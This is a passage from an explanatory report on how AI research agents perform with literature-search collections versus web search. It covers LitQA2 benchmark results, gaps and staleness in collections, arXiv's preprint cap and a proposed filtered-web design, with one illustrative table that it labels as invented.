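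On both tests, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o is much larger than the gap between the best literature tool and the best web product. With the same agent and tools, GPT-5's accuracy on LitQA2 was 60 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's. Anyone choosing a system would gain more from a stronger model than from switching a strong model from web search to literature search.

Results also vary between literature search methods. In another EMBL test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether published evidence supports claims about how proteins interact. It agreed with expert curators on 51 percent of the claims when it searched PubMed and Semantic Scholar, and on 66 percent when it used Librarian. That 15-point gap is wider than the 8.6-point gap between literature search and web search on LitQA2.

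General web search looks weakest at finding papers. Bragg and colleagues measured whether systems could find the source paper for each LitQA2 question. Their Paper Finder scored 90.7 percent, GPT-5 with the shared tools 82.7 percent, and You.com's web search tool 36.0 percent. On 267 harder requests for papers, mostly in computer science, they scored 39.7, 26.4 and 7.2 percent respectively. You.com is only one search engine, but an index that also covers shops and newspapers is at a disadvantage in finding papers. Even Paper Finder scored below 40 percent on the harder requests, so users can't assume its results are complete.

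Specialised tools don't always do better than general ones outside the laboratory sciences either. *OpenBioRQ* cites a 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper by Vishwanath and colleagues, *Generalist large language models outperform clinical tools on medical benchmarks*.

### What collections leave out and what they let in

A collection can only help with papers it holds in a form that software can read. Of the 108 LitQA2 questions that the EMBL team dropped, 50 had a source paper that Europe PMC lists as available in full, but the software couldn't fetch it, in some cases because Europe PMC had only a PDF. The other 58 questions had source papers with no full text there. Guo and colleagues got around paywalls by downloading papers through Cornell University into a private store, which other researchers can't easily copy.

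Collections also leave out whole kinds of evidence, which the model then can't report to users. Librarian ignores figures and supplementary files and reads tables only as plain text. A collection of papers doesn't cover patents or trial registries, both of which Laurent and colleagues included in their benchmark. The superconductivity collection excludes theoretical papers, even though some of the 67 questions are about which theory the evidence supports.

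Collections also go out of date. The newest review article behind the superconductivity collection dates from 2020, so apart from the 28 added papers, the collection contains almost nothing more recent. A live index such as Europe PMC avoids that problem, but old papers can still mislead a model. NotebookLM presented an early idea about how electrons pair up in some cuprates as a current view, although later papers in the same collection had overturned it. Adding new papers doesn't help if the model treats a 1990s result and its refutation as equally good opinions. Retracted papers are a worse case of this problem, and the research tools in the 2025 retraction test handled them badly.

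Collections include papers that have not been peer reviewed, and AI is making such papers easier to write. Moderators check submissions to arXiv, the preprint server that physicists and computer scientists use most, but do not send them for peer review. Its notice *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026) limits each submitter to two papers a month and describes the cap as a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026).

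A cap on how many papers each person can submit doesn't control their quality. At October's rate, arXiv would add about half a million papers a year, and Semantic Scholar and other large indexes include them. Literature search may not filter out the weak ones, because a search that ranks papers by how well their words match the question could rank a weak paper on that exact question above a careful study with a broader title. Limiting the search to peer-reviewed papers would remove some of the weak papers but also many of the newest results, which is why most large collections accept preprints.

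### Searching the web with a filter

An agent between these two extremes could search the whole web but would choose sites that suit the question, check each paper against a database of retractions, and open the full text before answering. Sun and Peng's MagTrace already includes retraction and publisher checks, though it searches scholarly databases instead of the web.

Some evidence supports each part of this design. The neurology study shows that a filter can improve answers, although its filter was unusually favourable. Xie and colleagues found that models abstained correctly more often with Wikipedia than with the open web, so a narrower source may also make a model more likely to abstain when it can't answer. OpenAlex flags almost all known retractions, and a library login roughly doubled the number of articles that Codex found about the Spanish plume.

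Someone still has to choose the sites. Masanneck and colleagues propose having a separate model read the question, pick suitable sources for its medical specialty and pass only those to the model that answers. They warn that the design has to balance accuracy against completeness and how recent the information is. They haven't built it, and if the first model chose the wrong sites, the answering model would never see the right paper.

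Filtering by site also can't separate good papers from bad ones on the same site. A journal's website may host a retracted study next to a sound one, along with news stories and opinion pieces. Filtering out supplement shops and clinics is easy, but the model still has to judge the papers that remain.

The need for a filter may shrink as models improve. When the basic Sonar model cited at least one non-professional source, such as a blog or a news site, the odds of a better mark were half as high. For Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, the type of source made no significant difference. Weak sources may not have caused the lower marks, because models probably turn to blogs when a question is hard to answer from guidelines. Still, even Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, a fairly strong model, gained 8 points from the filter.

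Using the filter first and the open web as a backup would avoid much of the cost of a small collection. Suppose that on the 108 LitQA2 questions outside the EMBL test, web search would get 30 percent right and literature search 5 percent. Both numbers are invented. On all 199 questions, the accuracies would be:

| Strategy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Literature search only | 39% |
| Web search only | 48% |
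| Literature search where the collection has the paper, web search otherwise | 52% |

The combined strategy does better only if the agent can tell when literature search has failed, which GPT-5.4 did not do reliably. With literature search, it answered 15 LitQA2 questions incorrectly and declined to answer only four, so an agent that turned to the web only after declining would have kept all 15 wrong answers. It might do better to run both searches every time and open the papers when the results disagree.
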